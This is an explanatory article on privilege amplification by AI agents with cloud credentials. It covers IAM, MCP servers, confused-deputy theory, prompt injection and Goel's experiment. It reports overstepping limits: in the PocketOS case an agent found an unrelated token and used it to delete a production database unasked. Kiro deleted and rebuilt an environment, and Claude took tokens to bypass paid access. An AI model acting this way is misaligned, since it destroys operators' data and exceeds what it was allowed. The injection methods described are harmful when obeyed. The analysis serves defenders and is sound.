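# Privilege amplification by AI agents with broad cloud credentials

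## How a cloud account is controlled and how an AI agent gets access to it

Privilege amplification by AI agents is a cloud security problem that arises when someone can direct a software agent to do things in a cloud account that they do not have permission to do themselves. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools to read files, run commands and send requests to other systems, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies rent servers, storage and databases from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and connect agents to their accounts there. An agent that builds or repairs systems in an account needs permission to create, change and delete them, and the people who instruct it often have fewer permissions than it does.

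### Control plane and data plane

Customers do everything in a cloud account, from renting a server to opening a file, by sending requests to a programming interface (API), and the provider's software accepts or refuses each request. The interfaces for creating, changing and deleting an account's resources and permissions make up the control plane. Those for reading and writing the contents of existing resources make up the data plane. For example, deleting a database is a control-plane operation, and reading a row from it is a data-plane operation.

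AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them. In the document's example, a single control-plane request to launch a virtual server requires AWS to find a physical host with spare capacity, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, add firewall rules and generate credentials. Those credentials can give the new server permissions of its own.

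Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that all control-plane requests on Azure go to one central service, Azure Resource Manager, while data-plane requests go to an address specific to the individual database or storage account and may need a separate login. The web portal, command-line tools and scripts that build infrastructure all call the same control-plane interfaces, as Microsoft notes in its guidance for programmers. An agent that holds an administrator's credentials can therefore use those interfaces to send the requests that the administrator could send by hand.

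Protection on one plane does not carry over to the other. In Microsoft's example, a lock that prevents users from deleting a database does not prevent them from deleting the data inside it with queries. The control plane also includes the interfaces for changing permissions, so some control-plane permissions allow their holder to change other permissions.

### Principals, policies and roles

A principal is any identity, human or software, to which a cloud can grant permissions. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, AWS's Identity and Access Management service (IAM) first authenticates the sender of a request by matching the sender's credentials to a principal that the account trusts. It then authorizes or refuses the request by checking the policies that apply. A policy is a document that allows or denies specified actions on specified resources, sometimes only under certain conditions.

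Several policies can apply to one request, and AWS combines them by fixed rules. It denies every request by default. An allow in one of these policies overrides that default, but a deny in any of them overrides every allow. Some policies grant nothing and only limit what others can grant. The main exception to these rules is the root user, the login that comes with the account, whose requests AWS generally allows.

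A role is a set of permissions that a principal or a running program can take on temporarily. Each AWS role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. When a principal assumes the role, AWS issues temporary credentials, which last an hour in the sample code that AWS publishes for agents. An ordinary IAM user's access key is a long-term credential that works until someone disables or deletes it. A program that assumes a role can also attach a session policy, which limits the session to the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. If the role allows reading and deleting files and the session policy allows only reading, the program can only read files.

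Many systems outside the cloud's own permission service, such as a code-hosting site or a sales database, use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user allow an application to act in their account without giving it their password. The application receives an access token with scopes, which are labels for kinds of access such as reading files or sending mail. Scopes are seldom specific to a task, so a token for reading files works on every file the scope covers, including those unrelated to the job. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* lists OAuth, cryptographically signed requests and plain API keys as the ways agents connect to AWS and to other companies' services.

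The three large clouds use different names for much the same access controls. Programs identify themselves with IAM roles on AWS, managed identities on Azure and service accounts on Google Cloud, according to a list that the data-platform company Snowflake (2025) gives its customers. AWS and Google Cloud both call their permission systems IAM, while Azure calls its system role-based access control. On Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a list of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity, whereas an AWS role is itself an identity that a program assumes. In practice the result is similar, since the program runs with permissions that someone attached to it in advance.

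### From a tool call to the cloud's decision

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these exchanges, and an MCP server is a program that uses the protocol to offer tools to an agent.

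Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant on a laptop to delete unused test databases, and the assistant is connected to the AWS MCP Server, which AWS runs. The model lists the databases, classifies one as unused, and writes a tool call to delete it. A small proxy program on the laptop signs the call with the developer's credentials and sends it to the MCP server. The server verifies the signature, adds one label marking the request as coming through an AWS-managed MCP server and another giving the server's name, and forwards the request to the database service. According to AWS's description of the design, the database service, not the MCP server, checks whether the developer's existing policies authorize the request. If they allow the deletion, it goes ahead.

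AWS's *Processing the request context* lists the information used in the check: the principal, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as a table name or a tag, and data about the environment such as the network address, the client software and the time of day. The list does not include the developer's sentence, the model's reasoning or the purpose of the deletion. A deletion that the developer wanted and one that the model chose by mistake can therefore produce identical requests, which IAM will treat alike.

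The labels narrow this gap a little, because a customer can use them to write a policy that lets a developer delete files directly but refuses the same operation when it comes through an MCP server. Customers who run their own MCP servers can get a similar effect with session tags, which the server's code attaches when it assumes a role and which can also name a project or purpose. AWS's security guidance points out that callers cannot forge the labels AWS's own servers add, while customers who rely on tags have to trust that nobody has modified their server. A request carries neither the label nor the tag if the agent can run shell commands and calls AWS directly with the developer's credentials.

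Even a genuine label shows only that the call came through an MCP server. In the same guidance, AWS gives a sample log record for a file that was read this way. The record lists the developer's role, the session name, the operation and the MCP server as intermediary, but not what anyone asked for. AWS classes these calls as data events, which its logging service records only if the customer has turned that on, so some accounts will not have even this record.

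AWS has begun to add ways to identify individual agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that the company announced IAM for Agents in December 2026, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes agents running under the same role, so that policies and logs can refer to a specific agent. This helps establish which agent acted, but does not by itself show whose instruction the agent was following.

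### Where the agent's credentials come from

Because the decision depends so heavily on the principal, what an agent can do depends largely on whose credentials it uses. A coding assistant on a developer's machine usually takes them from the developer's local profile, a stored set of credentials that the assistant's configuration file refers to by name. The developer picks the profile, and AWS observes that, without other controls, developers often pick their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. Whoever set up those permissions was relying on human judgment, expecting, for example, that an administrator who may delete anything would recognize a production database and leave it alone. An agent with the same profile can make thousands of calls in seconds. It has no permissions that the developer lacks, but anyone else who manages to steer it can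 use all the permissions in that profile.

On AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting platform for agents, the operator creates an execution role with a trust policy that lets the platform assume it. The role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the platform's settings cannot narrow them for a single invocation. To get narrower credentials for a particular tool, the agent's own code has to assume a role with a session policy. The template in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is fairly modest. It allows the role to fetch the agent's software image, write logs and metrics, call language models and obtain access tokens. Broader access comes from the permissions operators add so that the agent can do its work. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, everyone who uses the agent acts through that one role. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*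 (2026) describes the risk that an agent with no information about who is asking could return data that the user is not allowed to see.

A cruder arrangement leaves a token or key where the agent's programs can read it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes cloud-hosted agents with API keys, tokens and certificates in secrets mounted as files or in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Commands that the agent runs in its cloud environment can use these credentials even when the task doesn't require them. Security researchers call such permissions ambient authority.

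A managed MCP server acts with the user's permissions and has none of its own. AWS released four such servers in preview at its re:Invent conference in 2025, and AWS (2026) announced on 6 May 2026 that the most general of them, the AWS MCP Server, was generally available. One of its tools can execute any of more than 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials, and AWS expects to support new APIs within days of their launch. Another tool runs short Python scripts on AWS's side. The scripts have the user's permissions but no network access. A single script can chain many API operations, so one tool call may carry out a long series of actions.

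The figure of 15,000 shows why a list of an agent's tools can be a poor guide to its access. An agent whose only tool looks up prices is limited by that tool. But if the tool can execute any operation in the cloud's API, the list reveals almost nothing about what the agent can do, and the policies attached to its credentials set the limit. AWS's guidance therefore tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever they intended it for.

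### Prompt injection

An AI agent may also follow instructions from people other than its user, including strangers to the company that runs it. A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads for the task as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent treats as an instruction. An attacker doesn't need an account or a stolen password, only somewhere to put text that the agent will read, such as a code comment, a project's documentation or a web page. In one of Goel's scenarios, instructions in a repository's introductory file lead a coding agent to run commands, which inherit the credentials in the agent's environment. AWS describes an agent meant only to query database tables that an outsider's text directs to write or delete records. Neither case requires a flaw in the cloud's software, and Goel's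 threat model explicitly assumes that the infrastructure works as designed. The cloud accepts the request because it comes from a valid principal and the action is permitted. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Screening the agent's inputs takes few resources and catches some attempts, but Goel rates it an imperfect defense because hostile text can evade the screen and often looks much like legitimate text.

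## What privilege amplification means

Privilege amplification is a requester's gain in what they can bring about by directing an agent, over what they could bring about alone. A requester is whoever's instruction the agent carries out, which may be an employee, another program, or an outsider whose text the agent obeys. The definition compares two sets of actions, so a subtraction can express it. The field has no standard notation for this, and the one below is this reference's own:

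Gain(requester, agent) = With(requester, agent) − Alone(requester)

*Alone* is the set of actions the requester can bring about with their own permissions. *With* is the set they can bring about when they can also instruct the agent. Subtracting *Alone* from *With* leaves the actions they can bring about only with the agent's help. An action is an operation on a particular resource, such as reading one storage bucket (a named container for files).

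### An analyst and a shared agent

Suppose an analyst's policy allows them to read 2 storage buckets. The company runs an agent that all staff can send requests to. The agent's role allows it to read 40 buckets, including the analyst's 2, and to update 12 functions (small programs that the cloud runs on demand). The agent has a general-purpose tool that can carry out any operation its role permits.

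The agent's role allows 52 actions in total, because it can read 40 buckets and update 12 functions. The analyst can already read 2 of those buckets without the agent, so the direct gain is 50 actions, made up of 38 reads and 12 updates. The gain from the same agent varies with what each requester can already do.

| Requester | Can do alone | Can do with the agent | Direct gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
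| Analyst | Read 2 buckets | Read 40 buckets, update 12 functions | 50 actions |
| Engineer with the same permissions as the agent | Read 40 buckets, update 12 functions | Read 40 buckets, update 12 functions | None |
| Outsider with no permissions, whose text the agent obeys | Nothing | Read 40 buckets, update 12 functions | 52 actions |

Direct gain counts only the permissions in the agent's policy that the requester lacks. The full gain can be much larger because it depends on the agent's reach, which is everything the agent can obtain through any chain of permitted steps. For example, if the agent updates a function's code, the new code runs with the function's own role, which may permit actions that neither the requester nor the agent can take directly. Direct gain also counts all permissions equally, although access to one bucket of payroll records may matter more than access to 37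 buckets of public weather data.

The sets above include every action that the software around the model would allow, even if the model might refuse when the analyst asks for it, because a model that refuses a request may later accept a rewording of it.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounts a mostly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,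 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and authorize its use. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

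Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally for AI agents. They write R for the set of permitted links between users, agents and resources. A confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a logged-in user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In privilege amplification, the agent is allowed to access a target that the user is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query.

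In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) adds the requirement that the deputy use the privilege because the user sent it a request. An agent that reads the salary table every night for its own report is therefore not a confused deputy just because some employee lacks access to the table.

Privilege amplification exists whether or not anyone uses it, while a program becomes a confused deputy only when it acts. The 50 extra actions are available to the analyst before anyone sends the agent a request. If the analyst then asks for a file from one of the 38 other buckets and the agent fetches it, the agent has acted as a confused deputy.

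Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences: an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and services, and a hostile request can arrive inside an email or document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models inherently confusable. He argues that engineers can repair a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model.

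### Neighboring terms

Privilege escalation is the broader and more common term. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes its classic forms, in which a user exploits a bug to reach another user's resources (horizontal escalation) or to take full control of the machine (vertical escalation). Amplification doesn't require a bug, and it can leave the requester's own permissions unchanged. When the agent reads a third bucket for the analyst, the analyst's policy still lists only two. If the agent instead edits that policy to add the third bucket, amplification has led to escalation.

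Ji and colleagues define escalation by agents as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. Escalation is therefore measured against the task, while amplification is measured against the requester's permissions. If the analyst asks for a summary of a third bucket that they have no permission to read, the task requires reading that bucket, so the read is amplification but not escalation. If an engineer with all the agent's permissions asks it to update one function and it updates two, the second update is escalation but not amplification, because the engineer could have made it alone.

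*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses "privilege escalation" in a sense closer to amplification. Under its definition, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report. Both of them need permission to update the record, because Ben's report supplied the value even though he gave no instruction. Amplification is narrower, since it concerns only people whose instructions the agent carries out. The wider rule is more practical in one respect, because a system that applies it does not have to decide whether a passage in Ben's report was information or an instruction.

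In credential theft, the attacker takes a key or token and uses it without the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. Attackers can also use agents to steal credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a team of agents to compromise thousands of credentials, planning, building and running the campaign in under six hours. The attacker had set up those agents, and the permissions they collected belonged to the victims. Amplification ends when the requester can no longer direct the agent, whereas a stolen key works until it expires or someone revokes it.

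Excessive permissions are those that an agent holds but does not need for its work. They add nothing to a requester's gain if everyone who can direct the agent already has them. An agent can also amplify privileges without having excessive permissions. If the shared agent compiles a nightly report from all 40 buckets, it needs to read all 40, but the analyst still gains access to 38 of them. A permission that nobody has used yet counts toward the gain if a requester who lacks it could have the agent use it.

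Text can also gain authority inside an agent. Models learn to give a user's message more weight than the contents of a file. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around a model sometimes presents text from a lower-ranking source as if it came from a higher-ranking one. The agent's cloud permissions stay the same, but this can increase the number of people whose instructions it will follow, and who therefore benefit from those permissions.

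Other authors use the word "amplification" for different comparisons. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses "authority amplification via tools" to mean that a model with tools can do more than a model that only produces text. Goel applies "privilege amplification" to the automated pipelines that test and deploy software, because an agent that can start a pipeline gains indirect use of its production credentials. Goel's usage fits the definition above, with the agent as the requester and the pipeline in the role the agent usually has.

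### Four test cases

A customer who is locked out of an account asks a help desk's agent to reset the password. The customer could not do this alone, so there is a gain, and Siu and colleagues' condition, read literally, also holds. But the company built the agent to provide this service, so a gain is not a fault in itself. It also matters whether somebody with the right to grant the action has granted it to this requester. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider delegation secure when it is explicit, recorded and no wider than the authority of the person granting it, and a well-designed help desk can meet that standard.

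A 2026 incident at Meta shows how precisely such a grant has to describe the action. An AI-assisted tool sent password-reset links to locked-out Instagram users. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool itself worked properly, but a bug in separate code kept the system from checking that the email address a person gave was the one on the account. Outsiders could have links for other people's accounts sent to themselves, then log in if the account didn't have two-factor authentication turned on. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* gives the total from Meta's filing in Maine as 20,225 people, and Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the bug from 17 April to 31 May. The phrase "reset a password" describes both the service and its abuse, so the grant has to specify whose account the agent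 may reset and which address may receive the link.

Goel's enterprise agent is a clearer case of unwanted amplification. It helps developers across a company and has credentials for proprietary source code and internal services. A developer who cannot open a repository asks the agent to retrieve something from it, and the agent does so with the company's credentials. No software has malfunctioned, and the developer may not have meant any harm. Anyone who takes over the developer's login can also get what the agent can retrieve, which makes even an account with few permissions worth stealing. Goel offers this example as an illustration, and his experiment tested other situations.

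The third case is an outsider who acts through injected text. Siu and colleagues require the confused deputy's user to be logged in, and they treat injected instructions from outside as a separate kind of attack. *Delegation Without Trust*, by contrast, defines a confused deputy as an agent that injected content has manipulated. The definition of amplification covers the outsider, because the agent carries out the outsider's instruction. Suppose the engineer with all the agent's permissions asks it to summarize a document, and a stranger's text in the document leads it to update a function. Checking the engineer's permissions would not prevent this, because the engineer is allowed to update the function and the stranger is not. For this situation, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

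The last case began as amplification and became credential theft. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server, behind a web dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the dashboard's code silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. A stranger found it and prompted an agent to reveal its API key for a model provider. Over three weeks, the stranger used the stolen credentials to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the provider had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker did not access any sensitive information.

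The stranger used privilege amplification to get the key, which the agent could access and the stranger could not. Spending the credits afterward was theft, because the stranger no longer needed the agent. Almost all the losses came from the theft, but a single disclosure made it possible. When an agent can read its own credentials, a requester may therefore gain everything those credentials allow, for as long as they remain valid.

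### Why a shared agent amplifies by default

None of these cases required unusual permissions. The argument that a shared agent will normally amplify somebody's privileges has four premises:

1. The agent acts with the same permissions whoever is asking.
2. Those permissions include an action that at least one of its requesters may not perform alone.
3. The cloud checks the agent's permissions and not the requester's.
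4. Neither the model nor any other software reliably prevents the agent from using a permission that the requester lacks.

It follows that at least one requester can obtain an action through the agent that they could not obtain alone.

The first premise applies to agents with a single execution role, which is usual on hosting platforms such as AgentCore Runtime, but not to agents that use each person's own credentials, as the AWS MCP Server does.

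The second follows from sharing whenever the requesters' permissions differ. If the analyst may read 2 buckets and a colleague may read 2 others, an agent that can do everything either of them may do must be able to read all 4, so each of them gains access to 2 more. A shared agent avoids this only if its users all have the same permissions or if it lacks some of its users' permissions.

The third premise reflects the permission check described earlier, which does not depend on what anyone asked the agent to do. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. Text in one message leads a second agent to make a payment, and the payment service accepts that agent's valid credential.

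The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since a well-trained model might turn down suspicious requests. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a defense relying only on the model's text cannot guarantee this. They imagine two runs in which the model sees identical text and receives the same request, but the text includes a document written in one run by someone with permission for the action that follows and in the other by an attacker without it. A fixed rule based only on the text must decide both runs the same way, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the legitimate one. Distinguishing the runs requires the author's identity, which has to come from outside the model. The proof does not measure how often models are fooled, and a good model may still stop many attempts. The conclusion holds only by default because the operator decides whether other software compares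 the action with the requester's permissions.

Gallo reaches a similar result without considering language models. If a system authorizes an action because the program has a suitable permission, and the program may use any of its permissions for any request, then the system's rules allow a confused deputy. This result also shows only that the event is possible, not how often it happens.

### Delegation and misconfiguration

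One objection is that this is ordinary delegation. Bank customers cannot open the vault, but they can withdraw money through a teller who can, and many web applications query a database with more access than any user has. The objection is correct about the help desk, because the company decided that customers should be able to get their passwords reset.

The comparison with delegation works less well for the analyst. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, Ava has permission to take two actions, Ben has permission to take neither, and Ava explicitly authorizes Ben to take one of them. Nobody made a comparable decision about the analyst and the other 38 buckets. Whoever wrote the agent's role decided what the agent needed, and the analyst's access was a side effect. Web applications are a closer comparison, but their programmers usually write the available operations in advance and can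 put a permission check before each one. An agent with a general-purpose tool chooses its operations while it runs, based on a request in ordinary language, so its developers have no short list of operations to add checks to.

Another objection is that amplification is only misconfiguration, which a careful administrator would avoid by giving the agent fewer permissions. Some incidents fit this description. METR's dashboard should have required a login, and Meta's system should have checked the email address. Removing unneeded permissions also reduces the gain. If nobody needs the shared agent to update functions, deleting the 12 permissions that let it do so lowers the analyst's direct gain from 50 to 38.

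Hardy's compiler shows the limits of that remedy. The compiler needed some way to write its statistics, and the code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct. In Hardy's account, that code became wrong when Tymshare added the new permission, and to notice this someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a similar argument about MCP servers. An agent that logs in to one can use all its tools without a separate check for each, so even a well-configured server can give the agent far more access than anyone intended. The shared agent's remaining 38 reads may all be necessary for someone's work. To bring the analyst's gain to zero by removing permissions alone, the administrator would have to limit the agent to the analyst's own 2 buckets, which would make it useless to colleagues who need the others.

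## Credentials an agent inherits or finds

Removing permissions from an agent's role limits the agent only if it has no other credentials. An agent on a developer's laptop often runs with the developer's own login, and an agent that can read files may find a key that someone left in one of them.

### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is the set of permissions a program can use because of where it runs, rather than because someone granted them for the task. For a cloud-hosted agent, Goel includes stored credentials and the ability to start automated workflows, reach internal services over the network, and change shared databases and configuration. In one of his examples, an agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) with AWS credentials. While the agent processes a code repository that strangers can write to, it can use those credentials to open the company's storage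 buckets.

An agent can instead receive authority for one task only. Suppose a developer asks an agent to count the rows in a test database. If the agent relies on ambient authority, it may start with a role that can read, change and delete every database in the account, and every command it runs can use that role. If the software around the agent instead gives it no credential except a temporary one that can only read the test database, the cloud will reject any attempt to delete a production database, whatever led the agent to try.

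AWS explains that people who use a ready-made coding assistant can choose the role it starts with but cannot attach further limits to individual calls, so the assistant can normally use all of that role's permissions for every task.

An agent can get a credential in three ways, which differ in who chose the permissions and for what purpose.

| How the agent gets the credential | Example | Who chose the permissions, and for what | Where an administrator can see them |
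| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gives it to the agent | Execution role on a hosting platform | The operator, for the agent's work | In the policies on the agent's role |
| The agent inherits it from a person | Developer's local profile | An administrator, for the person's work | In the developer's policies, which may not mention an agent |
| The agent finds it | Token in a file | Whoever created the token, for some other job | Nowhere that connects the token to the agent |

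Even a credential made for the agent can become too broad. AWS warns that developers often add permissions as an agent gets new tools and leave the unused ones in place, so an agent that started with read-only access can end up with permission to write and delete across several services. An administrator can discover this by reading the role's policies, but credentials the agent finds are harder to track, because what it can do with them depends on the contents of every file it can open.

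### Goel's experiment

Goel tested how readily an agent uses authority that its task does not require. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. Its five tools let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Goel designed four scenarios and ran each ten times without a defense and ten times with one, for 80 runs in total.

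He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, accessing a secret or sending data to an outside address.

| Scenario | Unsafe behavior | Defense | Unsafe runs without and with the defense | Completed tasks without and with the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unneeded capability | The agent uses the shell when file tools would do | List of allowed tools | 40% and 0% | 70% and 60% |
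| Prompt injection | The agent follows instructions planted in repository files | Content filter | 90% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Ambient authority | The agent accesses secrets in environment variables | Cleaning of the environment | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Chained tools | A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

Of the 40 undefended runs, 33 were unsafe, compared with 5 of the 40 defended runs. All five were prompt injection runs, in which the filter had to separate hostile instructions from material the task required.

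The 40% in the first scenario counts runs in which the agent chose a more powerful tool than the job needed, not runs that caused actual damage. No secret leaked in any of those runs. In the other three scenarios, the share of runs that exposed a secret in output, logs or network requests equaled the share of unsafe runs.

The defenses that brought unsafe behavior to zero worked whether or not the model recognized an attack. A command cannot leak secrets that are not in the environment, and an agent cannot misuse a shell it does not have, so both zeros were close to guaranteed. The more informative result is that the agent still completed every task after Goel removed the secrets from the environment, so the tasks evidently did not need them. Deployed agents often need some credentials, and Goel leaves open how well the defenses would work in production systems where legitimate operations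 require broader authority.

The defenses also differed in their effect on running time. Cleaning the environment added 23 seconds, and the list of allowed tools added 36. The content filter added 3,219 seconds, or about 54 minutes, as the agent kept trying to get around the filtered text. The policy check saved 208 seconds because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

With only ten runs per condition, the drop from nine unsafe runs to five under the content filter might be luck. If the filter had no effect, a gap of four or more runs in either direction would still occur about one time in seven, by Fisher's exact test. Ten clean runs are also weak evidence that a behavior never happens, since an agent that misbehaves a quarter of the time would produce ten clean runs about 6% of the time. Goel presents the rates as illustrations from one model in four artificial scenarios, and says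 they are not estimates of how common such behavior is in practice.

Goel judged the agent's actions against its task, so the unsafe runs show escalation in Ji and colleagues' sense but not necessarily privilege amplification. The prompt injection runs are closer to amplification, because the agent acted on text that an outsider could have written, and secrets leaked as a result.

### The PocketOS deletion

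In April 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

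According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk in Railway's cloud. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

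The volume's backups disappeared too, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental businesses whose systems were missing their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* notes that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

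Some retellings name the wrong credential. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says that the agent found an AWS key, but both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token. The difference matters because an administrator could have used an AWS policy to limit a key to certain operations, such as managing domains. Crane says that Railway tokens could not be limited in this way.

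Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway customers could restrict a token. Crane writes that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered four levels of access. The broadest covers everything in an account, the next covers a single workspace, and the third covers a single project and can be narrowed to one environment. The fourth uses OAuth and gives an outside application the specific permissions a user approves. Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation screens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

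Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane about environments and resources, but Crane seems to be right about operations, at least for ordinary tokens. Railway has no read-only tokens, according to an answer marked as the solution in a Railway forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But if the custom domains belonged to the production service, Crane would have needed a production token, and even the narrowest one might have permitted the deletion.

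Written rules did not stop the agent either. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated its rules. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what led to the action.

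Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, accepts the explanation as given. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, he argues that the deletion was an access control failure and not hallucination, which is when a model treats something false as true. The deletion could have been both. If the agent did believe that the volume belonged only to staging, it made the kind of mistake that AWS's guidance classes as hallucination, and the token's broad access let the mistake reach production.

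Anthropic described other uses of found credentials in an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models. Two of the cases involved access tokens, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then queried the map's server directly. In the other case, the same model was doing internal work for an Anthropic researcher when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives each visitor a token, and it used one to query the database without paying. Both sources held public data that normally costs money, and none of the tokens could administer a cloud account.

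As in the PocketOS deletion, the agent in these cases used a credential for something other than what its owner had made it available for. Anthropic calls most of the behavior in its report "persistence", meaning the model worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, so a failed login or missing permission may prompt an agent to look for another credential. A few incidents cannot show how often this happens.

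### The dispute over Kiro

The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have. In the AWS outage of December 2025, by contrast, the agent involved reportedly had the permissions of the engineer using it.

In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, published by the Financial Times on 20 February 2026, Rosner-Uddin (2026) cited four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a customer-facing system, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the newspaper's account, that Kiro had decided that the best course was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's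 approval for the changes, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee described at least two production outages as small but "entirely foreseeable", and other employees linked the second to a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the December interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

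Both accounts describe an engineer with wide permissions. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It described the interruption as brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes that the exact date is also uncertain.

In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. It had earlier said only that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, according to The Decoder. Both statements can be true if something broke inside the company without affecting AWS customers.

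### Speed and missing judgment

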